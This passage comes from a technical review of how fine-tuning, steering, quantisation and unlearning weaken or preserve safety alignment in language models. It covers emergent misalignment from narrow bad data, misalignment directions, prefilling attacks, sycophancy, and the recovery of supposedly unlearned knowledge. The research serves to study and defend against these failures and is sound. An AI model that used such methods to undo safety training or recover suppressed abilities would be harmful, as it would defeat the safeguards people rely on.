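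| Llama-2-7B | 21.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

The repair was less complete under attack. When the researchers began each of Llama-3.1's answers with a few compliant words, 63.0 percent of the answers were harmful, compared with 78.4 percent before the repair and 47.4 percent for the original model.

These results look like a partial return to the original model. Harm and maths scores moved back towards their old values, and the loss on the new task rose slightly. Simple averaging might do the same, but Bach and colleagues didn't compare against it.

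They argue that fine-tuning leaves the structure of safety intact, because losses on harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.995 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.55 for Dolly. But a correlation ignores any change that is the same for every example. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful answer by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though the model had become less safe.

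### Whether the vector is specific to safety

None of these repair experiments adds a random vector of the same length as the safety vector. The closest substitutes are EnchTable's vector from an unaligned model and ROSI's badly extracted directions. Both did much worse than the intended versions, so direction clearly matters, at least for those two methods.

A random vector would still be an easy control to beat. A harder control is to average the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's until the averaged model has the same task score as the repaired model, then compare how harmful the two models' outputs are. This would show whether the safety vector does more than undo part of the fine-tuning. EnchTable's short vectors suggest that it can, but this is unknown for RESTA, LSSF and curvature-aware restoration.

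There is better evidence that these repairs extend to new kinds of harm. RESTA lowered harm on topics outside the set used to build its vector. Wu and colleagues built their vector from one dataset and tested it on four others and on ten kinds of jailbreak. Requests with a false justification still succeeded 25 to 45 percent of the time. ROSI's English direction raised Yi-6B's refusal rate for Arabic requests from 34.6 to 77.8 percent.

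This success is compatible with the evidence against a separate safety subspace. A repair needs only one direction that works with tolerable side effects, even if, as Arazzi and colleagues found, corrections for different domains are nearly perpendicular. But a defence that keeps updates out of certain directions protects safety only if all the directions that can damage safety have been identified.

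## Broad misalignment from small low-rank updates

Some updates that damage safety come from training data with no obvious connection to safety. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful and hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Bad behavior on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

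Researchers usually test for broad misalignment by asking open-ended questions and having a second model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. As Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues found that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent were on a wider set of 48.

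*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), made the effect easier to study. They used bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code, and built small, deliberately misaligned models from several families. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, summarise the result that matters most here, which is that a single rank-one LoRA adapter is enough. Such an adapter changes a layer's output for the input x by

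α(a·x)b

where a is the only row of A and b the only column of B. As in a rank-one edit, a selects the inputs and b is what the update adds. The update's norm is α‖a‖‖b‖. Researchers can therefore follow two vectors through training, and can scale the whole update without changing either direction.

### The turn in the adapter's direction

Turner and colleagues found that the adapter's direction turned suddenly during training, and they linked this turn to the emergence of misalignment. The model's behaviour also changed abruptly, both during training and as the adapter's magnitude changed.

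Scaling the adapter helps separate direction from magnitude. If an adapter saved before the turn stays harmless when multiplied by a large number, but one saved after it becomes misaligned, the turn must have changed what the adapter does. If both become misaligned, the early adapter already had a harmful direction, but its magnitude was too small. At ordinary strength these cases can look the same, because a harmful direction may have no visible effect until the update has grown.

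Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with financial advice. To measure a turn at step t, they took the adapter's vector v five steps earlier and five steps later and computed

cos(v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎, v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎)

The cosine is −1 for a straight path, 0 for a right-angled turn, and 1 for a complete reversal. For example, if a vector moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), the differences from the middle point are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine is 0.

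This measures a turn in the vector's path, not in the vector itself. A vector that moves from (1, 0) through (1, 1) to (1, 2) follows a straight path, but its direction turns by 63 degrees. The measure can also rise towards 0 just because noise outweighs the gradient for a few steps, since unrelated steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Rao and colleagues left out very short differences, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

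They found a spike near step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in misalignment. When they alternated between good and bad advice, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whichever way behaviour was changing. This is good evidence against using the turn as an alarm, but weaker evidence against the original claim, because they don't report scaling the adapters, and the misalignment scores they cite for the comparison come from adapters of rank 32 instead of rank one.

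### Whether separately trained models share a direction

In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a common direction in activations. They computed a difference of average activations for each misaligned model and compared these vectors across models trained on different data. The cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8. Removing the direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in others. Nadaf found similar agreement between separately trained models, 0.90 against 0.11 for his baseline.

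The training datasets in the companion paper had much in common, though. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared a wider range:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
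| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Changing only the data format lowered the cosine considerably. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing its own direction made it less misaligned.

Even the high cosines may overstate the similarity. A few directions dominate a model's activations, so two vectors can have a high cosine just because both have large components along those directions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, corrected for this by rescaling the activations so that all directions varied about equally. In Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The closest pair was code and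 medicine, at 0.27. Directions from separate training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise can't explain the low values. Most likely, the directions have a small part in common and a larger part that depends on the training data.

Models can share some internal components without sharing a direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, by their contribution to misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in three separately trained models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting a small set of weights identified using one kind of bad data reduced the misalignment caused by later training on another kind.

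Attempts to keep training away from the misalignment direction have had mixed results. When Drake and Eberstadt removed this direction from the activations during LoRA training on insecure code, 2.0 percent of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 percent when they removed a random direction. But with full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, pushing activations away from the misalignment direction raised misalignment from 19.2 to 28.4 percent. They suggest that training compensated by moving the weights further towards that direction.

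Nadaf removed a whole subspace from the activations and cut misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, although the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Projecting the same subspace out of the weight gradients had no effect, presumably because weight updates can still move activations into it through other layers.

### Why training might prefer the general solution

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice but stay well behaved otherwise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), compares this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned. They obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty on changes in the model's predictions. At equal parameter norm, the general solution had lower loss on the training data and was more stable when they perturbed the weights.

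A small example shows why needing less norm could matter. Let g and n be the distances that training moves the weights along a general and a narrow direction. Suppose the general direction is twice as efficient, and the loss is

L = (1 − 2g − n)²

The narrow direction alone fits the data at n = 1, and the general direction alone fits it at g = 0.5. Plain gradient descent from zero always moves g twice as fast as n, so it stops at g = 0.4 and n = 0.2. The general direction then supplies 80 percent of the fit (2 × 0.4), even though the loss has no term that favours generality. Adam moves the two weights in steps of about the same size, so it stops at g = n = 1/3, where the general direction supplies 67 percent of the fit. Efficiency therefore favours the general solution by an amount that depends on the training algorithm.

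Stability could add to this preference, because random variation between training steps is less likely to push a model out of a solution that tolerates disturbance.

Evidence that this happens in real models is mixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful example. This fits the idea that narrow solutions are hard to reach, but changing the schedule doesn't change how much norm each solution needs.

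Before fine-tuning, Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training loss changed as they moved activations along the misalignment direction. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code and about zero for a random direction, so moving along the misalignment direction reduced the loss quickly. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, and training on secure code didn't cause broad misalignment, so a direction that reduces the loss quickly is evidently not enough to cause it.

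They also penalised the squared length of the weight update during full fine-tuning on insecure code. If the general solution needs less norm, a stronger penalty should favour it:

| Penalty strength | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) | Coherent answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.12 | 9.9 | 59 |
| 0.0001 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.0 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 1.12 | 0.0 | 99 |

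Misalignment stayed very low, rising from 0.12 to 1.12 percent, or from one answer in 800 to nine, and more answers were coherent enough to count. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the size of the update doesn't explain why full fine-tuning avoids broad misalignment here. They are probably right, but their experiment is a poor test of the general argument. The stronger penalties stopped the model from learning insecure code at all, so the experiment didn't compare two solutions that fitted the data equally well.

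The training method also matters. After training on insecure code, 3.4 percent of the instruction-tuned model's answers were misaligned with LoRA, compared with 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, more than 20 percent were misaligned with either method. An account based on norm would have to explain why full fine-tuning can reach the narrow solution on one dataset but not the other.

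### Misalignment and adapter rank

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B on a narrow set of harmful answers about images. They asked it unrelated questions about other images and had a judge score the worst of three answers from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average score rose with rank, from 39.1 at rank 8 to 70.7 at rank 128 and 71.4 at rank 256.

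Raising the rank probably also made the update larger. They set α = r, so the multiplier α/r was always 1, and kept the learning rate fixed. By the growth formula in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, the average squared entry of the update is then proportional to r early in training, so the rank-256 update would be about √32, or 5.7, times as long as the rank-8 one. The rise could therefore come from the larger magnitude, the additional directions available, or both.

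Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite trend on Qwen2.5-32B with insecure code. Misalignment fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. They then varied the learning rate for the lowest and highest ranks. Here are those runs in order of training loss:

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose only (%) |
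| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8 | 19.6 |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The prose column is the better measure of misalignment, because many of these models answered ordinary questions with code. In that column, misalignment first rises as the model fits the data better, then falls. A study that covered only one part of this curve would find that more training makes a model either more or less misaligned, depending on the part. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the trend to the combined dose of rank and learning rate, not to rank alone.

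Each row is a single run. Dose alone doesn't explain the misalignment rate: full fine-tuning with a final loss of 0.159 gave only 0.75 percent misaligned answers, compared with 5.1 percent for the rank-64 adapter at nearly the same loss.

Other datasets may show only the rising part. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early avoided broad misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of performance on the task. With medical advice, though, misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

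### Steering strength

Cao and colleagues produced misalignment without changing the weights. They averaged the difference in activations between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original, multiplied this vector by a strength s, and added it to the original model's activations. On Qwen3.5-27B, a moderate strength gave the most misalignment:

| Strength s | Coherent harmful answers (%) |
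| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 37.38 |
| 3 | 12.78 |
| 5 | 0 |

At a strength of 5, the model's average coherence score was 4, down from 94 at s = 1, and only four of 313 answers were coherent enough to count as misaligned. This low count does not mean that the model became safe. Misalignment therefore peaks where the vector is strong enough to change behaviour but not yet strong enough to make the answers incoherent.

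These figures also measure something slightly different from those in the other studies, because the test consisted of harmful requests. A model can answer harmless questions badly and still refuse harmful requests. Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on the same benchmark.

Steering strength, norm and rank are different variables. Steering adds the same vector sv for every input, so s directly sets the length of the change in activations. With a rank-one weight update, that length depends on both the input and the update's norm.

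An update's rank doesn't determine its norm. A rank-one update with a singular value of 4 and a rank-16 update with sixteen singular values of 1 both have a Frobenius norm of 4. For an input of length one, the first can change the output by as much as 4 and the second by at most 1. A curve plotted against rank, norm or maximum output change therefore doesn't predict the curve for either of the other two.

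### What a small update can hide

An update with a small norm can still change behaviour substantially. Nadaf measured how sharply a behavioural loss curved along directions taken from the weight updates of misaligned models. The total curvature was about seven times that for the same number of random directions. Near a minimum, the change in loss is proportional to curvature times distance squared, so moving along the misaligned models' directions would produce the same change in only about 1/√7, or 38 percent, of the distance.

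A large change doesn't prove misalignment either. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiments, full fine-tuning moved the average activations 1.75 times as far as a rank-one adapter did but produced almost no broad misalignment.

Checking the update's direction is better in principle but still difficult. Drake and Eberstadt measured the share of the LoRA update's squared length that lay along their misalignment direction. For insecure code, the share was 3.7 times what a random direction would receive, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. With 5,120 dimensions, 3.7 times chance is only 0.07 percent. The excess almost disappeared when they built the direction without using any misaligned fine-tuned models.

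Nadaf compared weight updates with the gradient that makes misaligned answers more likely. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.019 with this gradient, and the first step on ordinary chat had 0.023. For the finished updates of three misaligned models, the similarity was five to seven times lower than for the first step on insecure code. A detector that flags high cosine similarity would therefore flag the harmless chat data before the misaligned models.

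Testing behaviour is more direct, but the choice of questions can hide the problem. Gulati and Raval's rank-8 model scored 39.1 on questions with images but only 1.2 on text alone. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the overall sycophancy measure (telling users what they want to hear) changed after fine-tuning, but one of its three component tests didn't change.

Li and colleagues measured how far each question's activations in the original model lay from the average for the training data. Questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across twelve combinations of model and dataset. A developer can choose better test questions by computing these distances before fine-tuning and including the closest questions, regardless of the update's norm.

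## Whether an added or removed behaviour survives later weight changes

An edited model that passes well-chosen tests may fail them after its weights change again. Developers fine-tune published models for new tasks and round their weights to save memory, and either step can undo an edit that seemed complete. How easily this happens depends partly on whether the edit removed an ability or only stopped the model from showing it.

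### Suppression and removal

An edit suppresses a behaviour if the model stops showing it but keeps the ability behind it, and removes the behaviour if the ability is gone too. Subtracting a task vector, for example, could do either.

Consider a network with two weights, a and b, whose output for the input x is abx. If b = 0, the output is always zero, so no test of outputs can distinguish a network with a = 0.1 from one with a = 1. The second network might have learned a task before an edit set b to zero. But a gradient step changes b in proportion to a, and the output then changes in proportion to a times that change. The second network's a is ten times as large, so its output starts to recover a hundred times as fast.

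*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small trained network. A unit that outputs zero for any score below a threshold can end up outputting only zeros while its score still distinguishes two kinds of input. Resetting a single bias (a constant added to the score) to its earlier value partly restored the output.

Researchers distinguish suppression from removal in different ways. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can recover it with the weights unchanged, and as erased otherwise. By this rule, the common unlearning methods NPO and RMU both erase knowledge. NPO is a variant of gradient ascent, and RMU pushes a model's internal vectors for unwanted text towards a random direction. The paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can still recover some of the knowledge, so the rule is too lenient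 for judging whether an edit will last.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked the tests on models where he knew whether the facts remained. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then made two kinds of comparison model. One kind had never learned the cities of the people to be forgotten. The other had learned them and then gone through unlearning that changed only its upper layers, so the facts were still present in the layers below.

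The table shows how well each test separates a model from one that never learned the facts. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and values near 0 or 1 mean nearly complete separation. The figures are for Qwen3-0.6B, except the range for relearning in suppressed models, which covers both language models.

| Test | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained on the last layer's vectors | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
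| Answer read from the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning after training on other forgotten facts | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The suppressed models scored only 0.51 to 0.55 on ordinary questions, so their answers didn't reveal that the facts were still there. All three tests in the table detected the facts in these models, but the tests disagreed about the real unlearning methods. For RMU, the classifier found no trace of the facts, yet the model relearned them faster than the original model, which had never unlearned them. Such a classifier finds only information that a weighted sum of the vector's entries can pick out, so a negative result doesn't prove that the facts were removed.

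The unlearned models also gave the right city a much lower probability than a model never trained on text about the person. With RMU the gap was 8 nats, or a factor of about 3,000. This warning sign is easy to check because it requires only output probabilities, and it appeared in every unlearned model. It shows that the edit lowered the right city's probability further than not knowing the fact would, but it doesn't show that the fact would return.

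### Changes smaller than a rounding step

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. In a common version, the distance between neighbouring values is

step = (largest absolute weight)/2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.29. With 4 bits, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 0.319 and 0.288, so nearly all of it survives.

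Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding could bring back much of what a model had supposedly forgotten. Among unlearning methods that also tried to preserve useful knowledge, models kept an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. These are their results for models that had to forget the Harry Potter novels, where a higher recall score means closer reproduction of the text:

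| Model | Recall, full precision | Recall, 4-bit | Useful knowledge, full precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, trained on retained data | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty on changed predictions | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO, trained on retained data | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 |

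Rounding didn't raise recall in the model that had never seen the novels, so the recovered text must have come from knowledge left in the weights. Removal by gradient ascent alone survived rounding only because it had destroyed the model.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how small the updates are. Unlearning methods use low learning rates to protect other abilities, so most weights round to the same value as before. *QUAIL* (2026) similarly explains that a change of less than half a rounding step often leaves a weight's rounded value unchanged.

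Rounding can also enlarge a small change instead of erasing it. With 4 bits, a weight that moves from 0.36 to 0.34 crosses a rounding threshold, so a change of 0.02 becomes 0.1. If every weight moves by a tenth of a step, and the weights lie evenly between the thresholds, about one in ten jumps by a full step and the rest round to the same value as before. The difference between the two rounded models is then about three times as long as the original update and has a cosine of only about 0.32 with it. The update is vulnerable to rounding because each change is small, and the damage is largely to its direction.

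The natural remedy is to make larger weight changes. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. With NPO and retained data, the model's recall of that text stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding. But with one version of gradient ascent, this method cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

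Some later methods avoid this failure, at least partly. *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose effect mostly survives 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a substantial gain in robustness from perturbing only about 0.1 percent of the weights. An edit can therefore survive rounding without changing most of the model, although a few weights can still move a long way.

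### Distance from the original weights

Fine-tuning can bring back forgotten material even when the new training data doesn't contain it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), using image classifiers small enough that they could train a comparison model from scratch without the images to be forgotten. They chose unusual images, such as odd-looking aeroplanes, because a model recognises typical ones whether or not it has trained on them.

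After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was about 50 percent, close to that of the comparison model. Further training on only the remaining images raised it to nearly 100 percent for several methods, while the comparison model stayed at about 50 percent. The unlearned models whose accuracy recovered most had moved the shortest distance from their original weights. Rounding the weights didn't restore accuracy on the forgotten images in these classifiers, so unlearning that survives one kind of weight change won't necessarily survive another.

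Siddiqui and colleagues then deliberately increased the distance between the old and new weights. One method added random noise to every weight and retrained on the images to be kept, and another added a training reward for moving away from the old weights. Both produced models that resisted relearning better than those from earlier methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

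This is better evidence for causation than a correlation would be, but distance may still not be the cause. Adding heavy noise and then retraining partly amounts to training from scratch, so it destroys stored information as well as increasing the distance. Distance alone can't be sufficient, because rescaling the query and key matrices by reciprocal factors moves the weights without changing the function.

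Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared distance with a measure of which weights had moved. For a weight Wᵢⱼ that multiplies input j, they define its importance to the unwanted data as

Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × (typical size of input j on unwanted data)/(typical size on retained data)

The weight's importance to the retained data, Rᵢⱼ, uses the inverse ratio. The score is the cosine between F and the squared update, minus the cosine between R and the squared update. Doubling the update leaves the score unchanged, so the score measures only how the change is distributed across the weights.

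They argue that an edit should survive later training on retained data if it changes weights whose inputs are near zero on that data. The gradient for Wᵢⱼ contains input j as a factor, so this training barely changes those weights. The argument is weaker if later training includes some of the unwanted data, because that data makes the inputs active again.

Across 30 unlearned models, their score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned, compared with −0.36 for distance. These are some of the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the invented authors of TOFU. Recovery is the average rise in extraction strength after three kinds of further training:

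| Method | Distance | Recovery | Utility before further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.57 | 0.198 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.122 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.420 | 0.561 |
| Pruning, earlier method | 120.6 | 0.079 | 0.486 |
| Pruning, their method | 81.4 | 0.058 | 0.494 |

In these comparisons, how far a method moved the weights was a poor guide to how well the removal lasted. NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but more than three times as much knowledge returned after RMU as after NPO. Of the two pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, the one that moved the weights less produced the more lasting removal.

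Chen and colleagues' score doesn't explain the difference between NPO and RMU either, since it is close to zero for both and slightly higher for RMU. Its strong correlation comes largely from separating the pruning methods from the rest, and they acknowledge that it ranks the other methods only coarsely. The evidence supports the claim that the choice of weights matters, but doesn't yet give a reliable way to predict how long an ordinary unlearning update will last.

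*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model kept the unlearned behaviour and relearned the missing ability much more slowly. Because the new model does not inherit the weights in which the ability may have remained, this method is closer to removal than any edit of the original model.

### Enlarging a safety update

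Developers have the opposite problem with safety training, which they want to last. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, proposed low-rank extrapolation, which strengthens part of the safety update before anyone fine-tunes the model further:

W_new = W_base + Δ + αUUᵀΔ

Here Δ is the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, and the columns of U are its k strongest output directions. Perin and colleagues chose the smallest k that preserved the aligned model's safety. For their main model, a Llama-2-7B that they aligned themselves, k was 6. With α = 1.25, the method multiplies the part of Δ in those six directions by 2.25 and leaves the rest unchanged.

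They then fine-tuned the model on several datasets and measured the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Later training | Without LoX | With LoX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 11 | 0 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52 | 7 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32 | 9 |
| Examples that give the model an obedient new identity | 84.3 | 42.3 |
| Harmful examples | 63 | 9 |

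Maths accuracy after training was 36.5 percent with LoX and 37.1 without, so the model could still learn.

The protection was less reliable in other tests. On a Llama model aligned with about a third as much data, the attack success rate after identity training was 81.3 percent with LoX, up from 69.3 percent without it. On Mistral-7B, LoX made almost no difference after training on Alpaca. One Mistral model produced nonsense until the researchers reduced α to 0.5. LoX also gave no benefit at the highest learning rate they tried for maths.

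A larger update might last longer because it can move the model further from the point where its behaviour changes. Suppose a model is safe as long as its position along some line is above 0. Safety training puts it at 1, and later fine-tuning moves it back by 1.5, to −0.5. If the developer first extends the safety update to 2.25, the same fine-tuning leaves the model at 0.75, which is still safe. Moving the model 2.25 units in an unrelated direction wouldn't help, because it wouldn't increase the distance from 0 along this line.

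Perin and colleagues' map of the surrounding weights is consistent with this. The original aligned model lay in a narrow safe valley, and LoX moved it to a wider, flatter region further from the boundary. Extending the whole update, which changes its magnitude but not its direction, worked less well than extending only the strongest directions and produced meaningless text sooner. The tests of safety subspaces found that strong alignment directions also affect other abilities, so LoX's success doesn't show that those six directions are specific to safety.

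They also report that the strengthened directions made up a larger share of the total update after fine-tuning when they had used LoX. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because adding to those directions automatically increases that share.

### Drift back towards earlier behaviour

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training because new training tends to pull a model back towards its earlier behaviour. On this account, the model's long early training establishes its dominant behaviour, and later alignment moves it only a short way from there. If harmless fine-tuning moved weights in random directions instead, it would rarely undo safety training.

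The paper defines a reversion direction from the model's training history and compares it with the change in the model's activations during harmless fine-tuning. In the main experiment, the cosine between the two rose from 0.429 after the first update to 0.647 by step 20. Blocking movement along the reversion direction lowered the cosine at step 100 from 0.648 to −0.211 and reduced harmfulness from 19.0 to 8.5 percent, with little loss of performance on the new task.

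The blocking experiment is the more important result because it shows that the direction affects behaviour. The cosines are harder to interpret. Every one exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but that threshold is easy to exceed with activations, as the comparisons of misalignment directions showed. The reversion direction is also in activations, not in weights, and the paper doesn't claim it is the only safety direction.

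In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that safety is sensitive to changes along a small set of weight directions, and that the first step of harmless training is almost perpendicular to them. They then prove that later steps can bend towards these directions because the training loss is curved.

For example, let y be movement that helps the new task, let z be movement in a safety-sensitive direction, and suppose the training loss is

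L = −y + cyz

At the start, y and z are both 0, and the gradient points purely along y. Training for a time t therefore moves y to about t. But the slope along z is cy, which grows as y grows, so z moves to about −ct²/2. If the damage to safety is λz²/2, it comes to

λc²t⁴/8

Training twice as long does sixteen times the damage, which could make a smooth decline look like a sudden collapse.

Springer and colleagues conclude that protection based on the initial geometry can't work. Their proof supports this for a check made only before training, such as choosing data whose first gradient looks safe. It doesn't show that a fixed constraint applied at every step fails. In the example, forbidding all movement along z keeps the damage at zero. Such a constraint fails only if the sensitive directions themselves change during training. Springer and colleagues argue that they do, but treat the change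 as a small correction in their proof.

Their experiments show that sensitivity to weight changes is concentrated in a few directions, but they don't test the fourth-power law. After full fine-tuning, a score for how far an update moves the weights along those directions separated most harmful datasets from harmless ones. The score is proportional to the square of the update's length, so some datasets may have scored higher only because they moved the weights further overall. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harm.

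The theory and the reversion experiment may describe different cases. If the first step is already well aligned with the direction that undoes safety, as the cosine of 0.429 suggests, curvature isn't needed to explain the early drift. But that cosine is between activations and doesn't measure the angle between weight updates, so both accounts could be right.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests that harmless fine-tuning may suppress safety rather than remove it. In its account, the model's internal representation of safety survives, but changes in the late feed-forward layers stop that representation from producing a refusal.

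### Traces of earlier training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the loss and return of alignment through a model's output probabilities. Let s be the probability of an aligned answer. For a small step of supervised fine-tuning, they derive a change in s that depends on two terms, which they call the rebound force and the driving force. In the simplest case, these are

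rebound = −s Σpᵢ² + (1 − s) Σqᵢ²

driving = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)tᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the next token is i if the answer will be aligned, qᵢ is the same probability for a misaligned answer, and tᵢ is the probability of token i in the training data. The driving term is positive when the training data resembles aligned answers. The rebound term comes from the model's predictions, because training lowers each token's score in proportion to the probability the model assigns it.

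Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, always with the same first word, while its compliant answers start with any of ten equally likely words. The rebound term is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If the refusals also start with any of ten equally likely words, the term is only −0.08. The driving term is close to zero for unrelated text, so training on such text should damage the repetitive refusals much faster than the varied ones.

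Huang and colleagues trained models on refusals with different amounts of variety. Among models that measured equally safe, those trained on more repetitive refusals lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions. This suggests that developers can make safety more durable by varying the training examples, without choosing a direction or length for the weight update.

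They then looked for effects of training that don't show up in measured behaviour. They trained models on safe examples, then on unsafe examples until safety was close to its starting level, and then on the safe examples again. Models with longer initial safety training became safe again faster, although all began the final stage with similar safety scores. The two-weight network behaves the same way, since an output of zero doesn't show how large a is.

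The same thing happened with positive and negative film reviews, and with emergent misalignment. Benign training quickly made misaligned models behave well, but when they were trained on the bad examples again, the misalignment returned faster in models that had first trained on those examples for longer. Two models can therefore give equally good answers but need different amounts of training to become misaligned.

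Huang and colleagues didn't measure the rebound and driving forces directly, because computing them for a large model is impractical. Their theory assumes that training data is limited and that training on one text has a fairly stable effect on another. They say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.
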